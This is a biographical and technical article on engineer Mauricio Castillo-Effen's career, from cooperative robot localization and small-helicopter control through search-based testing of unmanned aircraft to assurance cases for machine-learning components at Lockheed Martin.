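# Mauricio Castillo-Effen: career from robot localization to the assurance of AI

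## Education and doctoral research on robots and sensor networks

Mauricio Castillo-Effen is an electrical engineer who works on the assurance of autonomous and AI-based systems at Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories (ATL), the American defence company's applied research centre for autonomy, AI and related fields. Castillo-Effen earned a doctorate at the University of South Florida in Tampa in 2007, with a dissertation on how robots and small wireless devices can work out their own positions. A research post at GE Global Research followed, which included work on testing unmanned vehicles. The Org, a careers site, lists Castillo-Effen as a Lockheed Martin Fellow in an undated profile, *Mauricio C*. Castillo-Effen also co-organized SafeAI, the AI safety workshop held with the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The AAAI-2023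 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives Castillo-Effen's affiliation as ATL in Arlington, Virginia.

Three terms from Castillo-Effen's later work are useful here. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim such as "safe for this mission". Test and evaluation is the defence and engineering practice of testing a system and judging the results before fielding it. The AAAI symposium *Assured and Trustworthy Human-centered AI (ATHAI)* (2023) called for test and evaluation of AI systems at multiple stages. Castillo-Effen's doctoral work belongs to an older part of engineering, the estimation and control of physical systems.

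### Degrees, teaching and a flood-warning project

The fullest list of Castillo-Effen's degrees is in a short biography published by PRECISE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, while Castillo-Effen worked at GE. It lists three degrees in electrical engineering: a bachelor's from the University of Applied Sciences of Hannover in Germany, a master's from "University of San Simon/TU Delft" (Universidad Mayor de San Simón in Bolivia and the technical university at Delft in the Netherlands), and a doctorate from South Florida. The Org confirms the San Simón master's and the South Florida doctorate but does not mention Delft. Only the doctorate has a firm date.

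The Org's profile lists a past associate professorship at Universidad Privada Boliviana, while PRECISE's profile describes Castillo-Effen as a visiting professor there while at GE. These could be two appointments or the same one under two titles. Both profiles also mention adjunct teaching at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State.

By late 2004 Castillo-Effen was working in South Florida's electrical engineering department on a system to warn people in the Andean region of Venezuela of flash floods. *Wireless sensor networks for flash-flood alerting* (Castillo-Effer, Quintela and colleagues, 2004) described the system ("Castillo-Effer" is a misspelling in the bibliographic record). Its key component was a wireless sensor network, a set of small devices, usually battery-powered, each with sensors, a little computing power and a radio. The network would monitor the environment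 and, once a flood began, track it as it developed. The co-authors included Daniel Quintela, Ramiro Jordan, Wayne Westhoff and Wilfrido Moreno, who was later Castillo-Effen's main doctoral supervisor.

The project was still at the concept stage, and the team was working on system-level design. The paper covers the main constraints and proposed solutions, so it does not show that such a network would have given a warning in time.

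A report of rising water helps track a flood only if the sensor's location is known. This is a clear technical link between the Venezuelan project and Castillo-Effen's dissertation topic, although no document connects the project to his choice of topic. *Probabilistic Estimation Algorithm for Cooperative Localization in Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Castillo-Effen, Labrador and colleagues, starts from the premise that many applications, and many of a network's own internal mechanisms, require each device's location.

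### The dissertation on cooperative localization

Castillo-Effen's 2007 dissertation in electrical engineering, "Cooperative Localization in Wireless Networked Systems", was about localization, the problem of estimating where a device is. Moreno was the major professor and Kimon Valavanis the co-major professor. Miguel Labrador, who worked on wireless networks, sat on the committee.

Castillo-Effen had practical objections to the existing methods. GPS depends on existing infrastructure, and other methods send every measurement to a central computer. Roboticists mostly relied on simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot builds a map of its surroundings while locating itself on it. Castillo-Effen considered this slow, and it needs laser range finders or cameras. The dissertation's alternative is cooperative localization, in which networked devices measure their distances to one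 another and share their position estimates. The wireless interface that a device already uses for communication then also serves as a sensor of the outside world.

The dissertation begins with requirements and with metrics for judging a localization system before moving to algorithms and communication protocols. That order is typical of systems engineering. It also fits the interests of Moreno, whose entry in the University of South Florida's *Faculty and Staff* pages strongly emphasizes model-based systems engineering, which organizes a design around formal models of the system. But the entry describes Moreno's current research, so it is weak evidence of how Moreno supervised a thesis in 2007.

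Two case studies support the argument, one on sensor networks and one on teams of ground robots. The clearest account of the procedure for sensor networks is in *Collaborative Autonomous Unmanned Aerial – Ground Vehicle Systems for Field Operations* (Valavanis, 2008), the final report on a US Army project that supported the research. Valavanis describes it roughly as follows.

1. One device acts as a beacon and broadcasts a "chirp". The chirp combines an ultrasonic pulse with a short radio message, and the message contains the beacon's estimate of its own position and a measure of the uncertainty in that estimate.
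2. Each device within range acts as a listener and computes its distance from the beacon.
3. The listener uses that distance, together with the position in the message, to update its own position estimate.
4. Another device takes a turn as beacon. Every device has both a transmitter and a receiver, but it cannot use both at once.

Valavanis assumed ranging hardware like that of Cricket, an indoor location system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cricket measures distance by sending a radio message and a sound pulse at the same time. The radio message arrives almost instantly, while the pulse travels at about 343 metres per second, so a gap of 14.6 milliseconds between them means a distance of about 5 metres.

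One such distance leaves a good deal open. On flat ground it places the listener somewhere on a circle around the beacon, and a single best guess with an error margin is a poor description of a circle. A particle filter copes better. It is a method that estimates an unknown state by keeping many weighted guesses, the particles, and updating the weights with each measurement. If the ranging error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the standard update is

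new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(z − d)² / 2σ²)

where z is the measured distance, d is the distance from the beacon to the particle, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The filter then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

This example illustrates particle filters in general, not the dissertation's own algorithm. Suppose a listener measures its distance to the beacon as 5.0 m, with a Gaussian error of 0.2 m, and holds three equally weighted particles at distances of 4.9 m, 5.6 m and 3.0 m. The exponential is about 0.88 for the first particle, 0.011 for the second and practically zero for the third. After rescaling, the particle at 4.9 m has a weight of about 0.988, the one at 5.6 m about 0.012, and the one at 3.0 m practically zero.

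The same example suggests why a chirp includes the beacon's uncertainty. Suppose the beacon's position is off by a typical 0.5 m along the line to the listener. One simple way to allow for this is to add the two variances, which raises σ from 0.2 m to about 0.54 m. The weights become roughly 0.646, 0.353 and 0.001, so the particle at 5.6 m keeps a meaningful weight. Without some such allowance, neighbours would treat a badly located beacon's position as exact, shift their own estimates toward wrong positions, and pass on the error when they broadcast.

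Three particles are too few for an ordinary particle filter. After one measurement, a single guess holds nearly all the weight, and if that guess is wrong, the filter has little left to recover from. Particle filters therefore usually keep hundreds or thousands of particles. A thousand particles on a plane, each with two coordinates and a weight at four bytes apiece, need 12 kilobytes, and the device must recompute every weight at every chirp. A laptop can do this easily, but it is a heavy load for a battery-powered sensor that must also run a radio. Castillo-Effen and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that uses the particle filter's approach but needs fewer particles. A designer can adjust it to the accuracy an application requires and to the limits of the hardware.

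The algorithms use energy as well as memory, because each chirp takes energy to broadcast. The study's main metric was the total number of chirps the network broadcasts before the devices reach their final position estimates. An algorithm that converges slowly needs more chirps, which shortens the life of the network even if the final estimates are accurate.

The team tested the sensor-network algorithm in simulation, using MATLAB, a standard program for numerical computing. The simulation randomly placed devices in a field and randomly picked beacons. At each step, the devices within range received a distance with Gaussian noise added and updated their particles. Valavanis reports that the method kept the convergence and accuracy of a particle filter with fewer particles, and calls the results promising, but the summary contains no error figures. The simulated noise was also milder than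 in real ultrasonic measurements, where echoes and blocked paths tend to make distances too long, sometimes by a lot. Errors that large are nearly impossible under a Gaussian model. The simulations therefore support the algorithm under its own assumptions but don't show how it would perform in a cluttered building.

*Adapting Sequential Monte-Carlo Estimation to Cooperative Localization in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Castillo-Effen, Moreno and colleagues, 2006) was an early version of the journal paper Castillo-Effen later wrote with Labrador, Moreno and Valavanis. It appeared at an IEEE meeting on mobile and sensor networks in Vancouver. "Sequential Monte Carlo" is another name for the particle-filter family.

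Because a robot moves, its position estimate must be updated. A robot can estimate its own motion with strap-down inertial navigation, in which accelerometers and gyroscopes fixed to its body measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up over time to get a position. This form of dead reckoning starts from the last known position and needs no outside signal, but its errors grow over time. For example, a constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²).

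Castillo-Effen divided localization between two kinds of filter. An extended Kalman filter does the dead reckoning. It keeps one best estimate of the robot's state and a matrix describing the uncertainty, and at each step it approximates the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones. This takes little enough computation to keep up with the inertial sensors, which deliver data at a high rate. Particle filters then correct the result using distances and messages from other robots. These arrive less often, and a distance alone places the robot anywhere on a circle, an ambiguity that a Kalman filter represents badly. Castillo-Effen presented this division as new and argued that other localization schemes could incorporate the cooperative method to become faster and more accurate. The overall design remained a conceptual solution that could be adapted to different applications.

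### The Army vehicle project and helicopter control

Castillo-Effen worked on unmanned vehicles through the wider project surrounding his thesis. From March 2006, the US Army Research Office funded a South Florida team to develop aerial and ground vehicles that could operate together. Valavanis led the team, and Moreno and Labrador were the other faculty members. Castillo-Effen was one of eight graduate students on the grant, which paid for the equivalent of 40 percent of a full-time position. Valavanis lists him as one of four who received doctorates.

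The team built and tested four ground vehicles, all converted radio-controlled trucks, and one helicopter. All five used the same on-board computer design, a plywood box weighing under three pounds that held a 2 GHz Pentium processor, a GPS receiver and an inertial sensor. Moving the box from one vehicle to another took less than fifteen minutes. A complete vehicle cost no more than $15,000, cheap enough for the team to call it "use-n-lose". The box also held a safety switch that let a person take manual control if a vehicle became unstable under computer control.

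In the project's publication list, Castillo-Effen's name appears on papers about localization and helicopter control, but other students and faculty wrote the papers on the on-board computer and formation driving. In the driving experiments, the trucks carried GPS and inertial sensors and exchanged positions to avoid collisions. They held an ellipse even after a simulated failure of one truck. Valavanis describes only simulations of the cooperative sensor-network algorithm.

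Small helicopters are hard to control because they are unstable without constant correction and because their motions are coupled, so an input meant to change one motion disturbs the others. *Small Unmanned Helicopter Simplified and Decentralized Optimization-Based Controller Design for Non-Aggressive Flights* (2006) deals with flight gentle enough to set the coupling aside. The lead author was Carlos L. Castillo, another graduate student on the Army grant, and Castillo-Effen, Wendy Alvis, Moreno and Valavanis were the co-authors. The approach, as Valavanis explains it, is to keep the helicopter's attitude angles below 2.5 degrees. The couplings are then weak enough to neglect, and an engineer can design a separate simple controller for each channel. However, the design covers little beyond hovering and slow flight.

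In the book chapter *Control Fundamentals of Small / Miniature Helicopters*, Castillo-Effen, Castillo and colleagues (2007) compared this kind of controller with more elaborate ones. They designed three controllers for the same mathematical model of a Yamaha R-50 helicopter in hover and judged them on agility, handling of noise, and robustness (how well a controller tolerates disturbances and errors in the model).

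The simplest was a PID controller, which reacts to the present error, to its accumulated total and to its rate of change. The next was a linear quadratic regulator. It chooses the control signals u that minimize

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where x is the vector of deviations from the desired state, and the matrices Q and R set how heavily to penalize deviation and control effort. In theory this design guarantees stability, but the guarantee assumes a perfect model and noise-free measurement of every state variable, and a real helicopter offers neither. The team therefore added a Kalman filter to estimate what the sensors could not measure, and warned that the robustness guarantee generally lapses at that point. The third controller used H-infinity design, which minimizes the worst-case amplification from disturbances to errors over all frequencies.

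None of the three designs was clearly the best. The PID controller followed a test trajectory most closely, but it was extremely sensitive to sensor noise and not robust enough. The linear quadratic design was robust and handled sensor noise well, but it responded a little slowly and separated the channels worst of the three. H-infinity was a reasonable compromise, although it strayed further from the set speeds on the test trajectory. Castillo-Effen and colleagues concluded that no design could combine high agility, small steady-state errors and robustness, and that the choice depends on the application. These results come from a linear model of one helicopter in one flight mode, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that one controller could handle every mode.

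The same four collaborators then worked on the PID controller's weakness in *Robustification of decentralized PID control for small unmanned rotorcraft* (Castillo-Effen, Castillo and colleagues, 2007). They started with an easily tuned PID controller and applied robust loop-shaping, which adjusts how strongly the control loop responds at each frequency, to make the controller more robust and less sensitive to noise. Their evidence again came from analysis and simulation.

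In the chapter, Castillo-Effen and colleagues acknowledged that the field was still far from practical use. Most successful autonomous flights had taken place under controlled conditions, usually with ground operators supervising. Collecting data for a helicopter model still required a skilled pilot to fly almost acrobatic manoeuvres without crashing, and each unmanned aircraft still needed more than one operator. They listed reliability and human-machine interaction among the obstacles to deployment, along with limits on payload and flight time.

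## Testing unmanned systems at GE Global Research

By March 2009, the date of a conference paper written with GE colleague Nikita Visnevski, Castillo-Effen was working in Niskayuna, New York, at GE Global Research, General Electric's corporate laboratory. A NASA list of papers on drone traffic still gives GE as Castillo-Effen's employer in September 2017, so the job probably lasted at least eight and a half years. It was probably the position that The Org lists, without an employer or dates, as "Sr Researcher in Intelligent Systems".

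Castillo-Effen's adjunct teaching at Rensselaer, in nearby Troy, already appears in the PRECISE biography, so he began it before he left GE. The courses and exact dates are unclear.

### Collision avoidance as a testing problem

*Analysis of autonomous deconfliction in Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Testing and Evaluation* (Castillo-Effen and Visnevski, March 2009) is about deconfliction, which means keeping an aircraft clear of other aircraft and of obstacles. The paper starts from the demand for unmanned aircraft that need less and less human oversight. Such an aircraft has to avoid conflicts by itself, both to survive and to protect buildings and other aircraft nearby. Engineers had already proposed many partial solutions, but Castillo-Effen and Visnevski found that a systematic way to test them was missing.

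They responded with a "systems capability technical reference model", a framework for identifying the different aspects of a deconfliction solution. A simple example (not theirs) shows why a tester might want one. Suppose an aircraft's sensor detects traffic at 300 metres and the two aircraft are closing at 40 metres per second, which leaves 7.5 seconds. If the computer needs 2 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and the aircraft needs 6 seconds to complete it, the aircraft is half a second late. Separate tests of the sensor, the computer and the airframe would miss this problem if each part met its own specifications.

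The 2009 paper is an analysis that suggests ways to develop test methods for civil and military aircraft but does not present a finished method.

### The 2010 proposal

A year later, Visnevski and Castillo-Effen (2010) addressed the choice of tests in *Evolutionary computing for mission-based test and evaluation of unmanned autonomous systems*. They argued that test and evaluation makes it possible to deploy unmanned vehicles and robots successfully. But in their view, robot developers were not used to treating thorough testing as part of development, and testers lacked tools for increasingly complex autonomous machines.

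The pilot of a remotely piloted vehicle does most of the adapting to circumstances, so testers can check that the vehicle responds properly to its controls and leave much of the rest to pilot training. An autonomous vehicle chooses its own actions, so testers also have to examine its choices, which depend on the situation. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors, such as wind, visibility and the speed of nearby traffic, with ten possible values each, give ten billion combinations. Testing each in a one-minute flight would take about 19,000 years. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would still need 19 years.

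Visnevski and Castillo-Effen therefore proposed an automated test planner that would look for a system's weaknesses in a specific mission while using test resources efficiently. The planner relies on constructive simulation, in which the vehicles, their surroundings and any people involved are all simulated. It uses evolutionary computing, a family of search methods loosely modelled on natural selection, to choose what to simulate.

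1. Encode each scenario as a list of numbers, for example the wind speed and the starting time of another aircraft.
2. Run a first batch of scenarios, often random ones, in the simulator.
3. Score each run by how close the system came to failing.
4. Keep the most revealing scenarios and recombine them, taking some numbers from one and some from another.
5. Mutate the new scenarios by making small random changes.
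6. Run and score the new batch, and repeat until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment from the paper. Drone A flies east at 10 metres per second toward a crossing point 200 metres away and arrives after 20 seconds. Drone B flies north toward the same point, also from 200 metres away. The search can vary B's speed v and its starting delay. If g is the gap in seconds between the two arrivals, and both drones fly straight at the same height, their closest distance in metres is

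10 × v × g / √(100 + v²)

A smaller distance makes a more revealing scenario.

| Scenario | B's speed (m/s) | B's delay (s) | Arrival gap (s) | Closest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 56.2 |
| First batch, 2 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 71.6 |
| First batch, 3 | 16 | 12 | 4.5 | 38.2 |
| First batch, 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 35.4 |
| Speed from 3, delay from 4 | 16 | 5 | 2.5 | 21.2 |
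| Speed from 4, delay from 3 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 84.9 |
| Fifth row with delay mutated | 16 | 7 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The search keeps scenarios 3 and 4 and swaps values between them. One of the offspring is worse than either parent, so the search discards it. The other is better, and mutating its delay brings the drones within 4.2 metres of each other. This mutation is convenient, and a real search would try many that don't help. A tester could try every combination of only two variables, but the method becomes useful with ten or twenty.

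Neither drone in the example tries to avoid the other. In a real test, the avoidance software would run inside the simulation and steer the drone, so the tester would have no simple formula for the closest distance and would have to run each scenario to find it.

The choice of score also matters, because a delivery drone that flees from all traffic and never delivers anything would do very well on closest distance. Tying tests to a mission, as Visnevski and Castillo-Effen did, lets testers count an abandoned delivery as a failure too. Conversely, a search that only minimizes distance may produce encounters so sudden that no aircraft could escape, and these reveal little about the software.

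The abstract of the 2010 paper describes the reasoning behind this approach but gives no results, such as how many faults the planner found or how it compared with random testing.

This kind of search does not measure how often a system will fail in service. If 30 of the 1,000 scenarios in a search end in a collision, 3 percent is not an estimate of the collision rate in service, because the search deliberately favoured dangerous scenarios. To estimate the real rate, a tester also needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs. A search that finds no collisions may also have missed the scenarios that cause them.

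Other engineers were working on similar problems. Planning slides from about 2010, hosted by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), set out a roadmap for testing unmanned and autonomous systems, with investment periods starting in 2011. The planners expected vehicles to become more autonomous and to move from working alone to working in teams. In *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Betts and Petty (2016) used search to generate difficult tests for vehicle control software in simulation. Their test cases combined starting conditions with sequences of faults, so the search could cover badly timed failures as well as difficult encounters. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory warned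 that autonomy was advancing faster than the ability of test ranges to evaluate it. The shortage of tools that Visnevski and Castillo-Effen described in 2010 was evidently still a problem in 2017.

### Drone traffic and patents

By 2017 Castillo-Effen was also working on traffic management for small drones. In *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations*, Kopardekar, Rios and colleagues described NASA's plan for such a system. They expected drones, typically weighing 55 pounds or less, to inspect pipelines, make deliveries and help in searches, often in the same airspace and around constraints such as airports and high winds.

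NASA lists three papers from that year by Castillo-Effen with Liling Ren and Han Yu of GE and Corey Ippolito of NASA's Ames Research Center. Castillo-Effen was the lead author of one, on computing "off-nominal" trajectories, the paths drones take when a flight departs from normal operation. Ren was the lead author of the other two, one on modelling the trajectories of small drones and one on sorting the drones into categories for traffic services. Engineers from the Georgia Institute of Technology co-wrote both.

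A rough example, again not taken from the papers, shows how the three subjects are related. Suppose a drone with rotors loses all power at a height of 100 metres while flying at 15 metres per second. Without air resistance or wind, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands about 68 metres ahead. A fixed-wing drone that can glide ten metres for every metre of height could land a kilometre away. To work out which people and aircraft are at risk, a traffic manager therefore needs to know the type of drone, how it moves and where it was when the trouble began.

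The page *Mauricio Castillo-Effen* on Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles patent records, lists 22 patents granted between 2013 and 2020, 21 of them under GE. Patents usually take years to be granted, so the dates don't reliably show when Castillo-Effen did the work, and a patent does not show that GE built or sold the invention.

Several of the earlier patents are about managing air traffic. Visnevski is a co-inventor on one of them, "Trajectory based sense and avoid", which was granted in 2015 and continues the subject of the 2009 paper. Six patents from 2019 and 2020 have robotic inspection in their titles. One of these, on a "self-localized mobile sensor network", returns to the subject of Castillo-Effen's dissertation.

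Another patent, granted in 2019 to Castillo-Effen, Timothy Johnson and Michael Durling, is for mission planning through formal verification and supervisory controller synthesis. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification. Supervisory controller synthesis automatically constructs a controller that blocks actions leading to forbidden states. Unlike searching for failures by simulation, both methods cover every case in the model, though a real drone may behave differently from its model.

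### What became official guidance

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains nonbinding recommendations for people who test military autonomous systems during development. It covers many of the problems in the 2010 paper. The similarities do not show that the GE work influenced the guidebook, because others had pursued the same ideas in the meantime.

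Visnevski and Castillo-Effen complained that developers did not see testing as part of their work. The Department of Defense now recommends that testers join a programme while its requirements are still being written, so that the requirements are complete and testable. It also recommends starting with small experiments on individual AI components and building up to tests of complete vehicles. The department points out that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user toward the designer, developer and tester.

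The department's recommendations also closely resemble the technical proposals of 2010. The department recommends constructive simulation, run faster than real time, to examine an autonomous system over "trillions of scenarios". At a thousandth of a second per scenario, a trillion scenarios would take one processor about 32 years, or 10,000 processors about 28 hours. The recommended methods also include mission-based testing and an automated search for outliers and for the boundaries of acceptable performance. The department matches this search to three challenges: safety, test coverage and "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily interpret. The search suits black box components because it needs only a scenario and its outcome.

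Testing an autonomous system in enough of the conditions it might face remains difficult. The Department of Defense estimates that such a system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates. It also warns against reading too much into code coverage, the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. A test in clear weather can run every line of a drone's software without showing how the drone behaves in fog.

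Black-box components built by machine learning make this worse. They may have no physical model that consistently predicts their output, so testers cannot safely assume that a system that works at two wind speeds also works at speeds between them. The department notes that coverage is harder to achieve when small changes in conditions have a large effect on performance. This sensitivity is also a problem for evolutionary search, which works best when similar scenarios have similar scores. If a system fails only in one tiny region and behaves perfectly well all around it, the scores cannot guide the search to the failure.

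A search also needs a clear definition of failure, but the department reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. The simulator may be unrealistic in some respects or leave out important conditions.

The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for tests on real vehicles, in which a separate, predictable monitor watches the autonomous system during operation and can take over to bring it to a safe state. The safety switch on the South Florida vehicles had a similar purpose but relied on a person. With an automatic monitor, testers can try riskier situations without losing the vehicle. But the department considers it a significant challenge to define the boundary at which the monitor intervenes, because the boundary depends on many variables at once and the monitor has to check it in real time. The monitor itself also needs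 testing.

According to the Department of Defense, no single test method can produce enough evidence that an autonomous system is safe and effective. It advises engineers to combine results from simulation, formal analysis, live trials and other sources in one assurance argument, but does not promise that all its recommended methods together will be enough.

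## AI assurance at Lockheed Martin and the SafeAI workshops

Castillo-Effen left GE for Lockheed Martin after September 2017, when NASA's list still had him at GE, and probably by November 2018. The call for papers for the first SafeAI workshop, with a deadline of 5 November 2018, lists him under Lockheed Martin. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists him at ATL in Arlington.

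ATL has more than 300 staff at three main locations. According to Lockheed Martin's *Advanced Technology Laboratories*, its customers include the US armed forces, government laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. Its research areas include hypersonics, cyber security, and verification and validation for autonomy, which check that a system meets its specification and does what its users need.

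The Org also lists Castillo-Effen as a former Head of Trustworthy Autonomy and AI. In 2022, he was an Associate Fellow leading the Trustworthy AI and Autonomy team, according to the biography for the talk *Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification*. By 2026, when he and Stephen Traub gave the talk *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, he was a Fellow and led the Trustworthy AI and Autonomy research area.

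### Assuring a component that learns

Engineers who write conventional flight software start from written requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test that code. An assessor can then follow each requirement through to its test. Collins Aerospace, describing its own DARPA project on autonomous aircraft, points out that civil aviation certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. A machine-learning component's behaviour comes from training data, so there may be no written rule to trace.

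A hypothetical delivery drone uses a neural network to check camera images for people in the landing zone. Nobody wrote down what a person looks like, so no particular lines of code correspond to the requirement "detect people". A correct answer on one photograph is also weak evidence that the network will be right about the next.

An assurance case for this drone might claim that it will not land on anyone when delivering to suburban gardens in daylight. The argument would rest partly on a data audit showing that the images include children, people lying down, and clothes that blend into a lawn, and partly on measured performance. Suppose the network misses nobody in 3,000 independent test scenes. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

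They might still want a backup, such as a thermal camera that stops the landing. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the thermal camera misses one in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. But both could fail together on a hot, bright day, when glare could make the network miss a person and warm paving could hide that person from the thermal camera. The assurance case would have to state and support the assumption that the failures are independent.

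All this evidence applies only to one version of the network, so if the developers retrain it, they may have to repeat much of the testing. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a paper from another DARPA-funded project, makes the same point about components that keep learning or adapting in service, since a change can invalidate an assurance case that assessors have already accepted.

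The words "suburban gardens in daylight" also matter because they specify a context. In *Evaluating Autonomy*, a talk at a 2023 robotics conference, Castillo-Effen argued that nobody can say whether an autonomous system works "really well" without specifying its context. An autonomous car that must halt at every stop sign fails if the sign is a picture on a placard. A cleaning robot that must throw away small objects fails if it throws away keys that someone has dropped. Systems engineers read a requirement with no stated context as applying in "all foreseeable situations", which leaves the amount of assurance work undefined.

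Castillo-Effen recommended borrowing the operational design domain from the developers of self-driving cars. This is a description of the conditions in which a system should function, such as roads, weather and time of day. An assurance case based on test scenarios would then need to show four things:

- The domains together come close to covering the real world.
- Each description represents its part of the world properly.
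- The chosen scenarios cover the description.
- The simulator or test site produces valid results.

He summed up the trade-off as "Context size ∝ Assurance burden", so a developer who restricts where a system operates has less to prove. The formula is a slogan rather than a measured law, and the burden could grow much faster than the context because each added factor multiplies the number of situations. One question he left open was how many scenarios are enough.

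### Estimating the failures a search has missed

Castillo-Effen had already worked on a narrower form of that question. The automated search that he and Visnevski proposed in 2010 could find failures, but a search that finds none may have missed some. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that estimates how much of the search space might still contain failures. Castillo-Effen was the only author from Lockheed Martin. Giulia Pedrielli, Tanmay Khandait, Surdeep Chotaliya, Quinn Thibeault and Georgios Fainekos were at Arizona State University, and Hao Huang was at Yuan Ze University in Taiwan.

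Part-X uses a score called robustness, which is positive if a simulated run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much. For the requirement "stay above the ground", robustness is the lowest altitude the aircraft reaches.

1. Simulate a few inputs from the search space and record the robustness of each run.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness ŷ of untested inputs and gives a standard error s for each prediction.
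3. Calculate the range ŷ ± 1.96s across the region. If the whole range is above zero everywhere, label the region safe. If it is below zero everywhere, label it unsafe.
4. Cut an undecided region into smaller ones, simulate more inputs in each, and fit a separate model to each.
5. Keep sampling the labelled regions as well, and withdraw a label if new results cast doubt on it.

For instance, a predicted lowest altitude of 50 feet with a standard error of 10 gives a range of about 30 to 70 feet, which counts as safe. A prediction of 15 feet with the same error gives a range of about −5 to 35 feet, so the algorithm has to examine that region more closely. It stops when it runs out of simulations or the regions become too small to divide. The models then estimate what share of the whole space is unsafe.

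Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified model of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Each simulation began with the aircraft pointing almost straight down, and the algorithm varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw within narrow limits. To pass, the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. The team ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with a budget of 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with uniform random sampling.

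| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random-sampling runs that found a crash | Part-X's estimate of the unsafe share (per million) | Lowest altitude Part-X found (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 0.06 |
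| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 61.7 |

Part-X was clearly better at finding rare crashes. The comparison may understate its advantage, because the shares reported for random sampling make sense only if each random run had about 250,000 simulations, fifty times as many as Part-X had.

The estimates of the unsafe share need more caution. Pedrielli and colleagues call the result at 2,338 feet conclusive, but their 95 percent interval for the unsafe share there starts at zero, so only the crashes themselves prove the system unsafe at that altitude. At 2,338.5 feet neither method found a crash, yet Part-X still estimated the unsafe share at about three in a million. The true share may well be zero, because each extra tenth of a foot in starting altitude raised the lowest point by about a tenth of a foot, and from 2,338.5 feet the worst run cleared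 the ground by less than an inch. Pedrielli and colleagues leave the test engineer to decide whether to tolerate such a remaining probability or run more simulations in the suspect regions.

They also prove bounds on how much of the space the algorithm mislabels, and these bounds hold with a calculable probability. The unsafe share is still not a crash rate in service, because it treats every starting attitude within the limits as equally likely. The study covered only three inputs and a system that always responds to the same input in the same way. The researchers named random behaviour and more inputs as the next problems.

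The F-16 model contains no machine learning. A tester could also apply Part-X to a neural network, but Pedrielli and colleagues did not. Part-X can handle some abrupt jumps in robustness because it fits a separate model to each region, but it still assumes robustness is locally continuous.

### From test results to assurance cases

DARPA's ARCOS programme funded Part-X. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* describes the programme's aims as automating the production of evidence about software and organizing that evidence for certifiers. Castillo-Effen presented Lockheed Martin's contribution, CertGATE ("Certification from Generation of Automated Test Evidence"), in the 2022 talk. Arizona Board of Regents' *CertGATE* records a DARPA grant of about $1.16 million for a project of that name from March 2020 to February 2024.

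Castillo-Effen complained that engineers still produced most evidence by hand and often failed to record its purpose and assumptions. Passed tests are hard to judge, for example, if nobody recorded which wind conditions they covered. CertGATE therefore packages each piece of evidence with the claim it supports, the argument connecting the two, and the context and assumptions. Castillo-Effen called the package an evidential assurance case fragment.

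His slides for *Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification* (2022) illustrate this with PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. The claim is that the drone never leaves its geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. This is written □(P ∈ G), meaning that the position P is always inside the permitted area G. An engineer first encodes the testing technique as a reusable argument pattern. CertGATE fills in the pattern for this drone and turns it into instructions for a search tool, which varies the shape of the fence, the take-off and landing points, the drone's speed, and the wind. The software then attaches the scenarios, their robustness scores and a confidence report to the argument. If the developers change the autopilot, they can rerun the same procedure.

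In the 2024 talk *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs*, Castillo-Effen proposed storing whole assurance cases as data that a computer can search. In a small example, the claim "The system is secure" depends on strong encryption and on passing all security tests. Only the tests have evidence, so a query for unsupported claims returns the one about encryption. He hoped that people would eventually ask such a system much harder questions, such as what risks come with using a neural network to control an aircraft in turbulence. The answer would depend on someone having gathered the relevant evidence.

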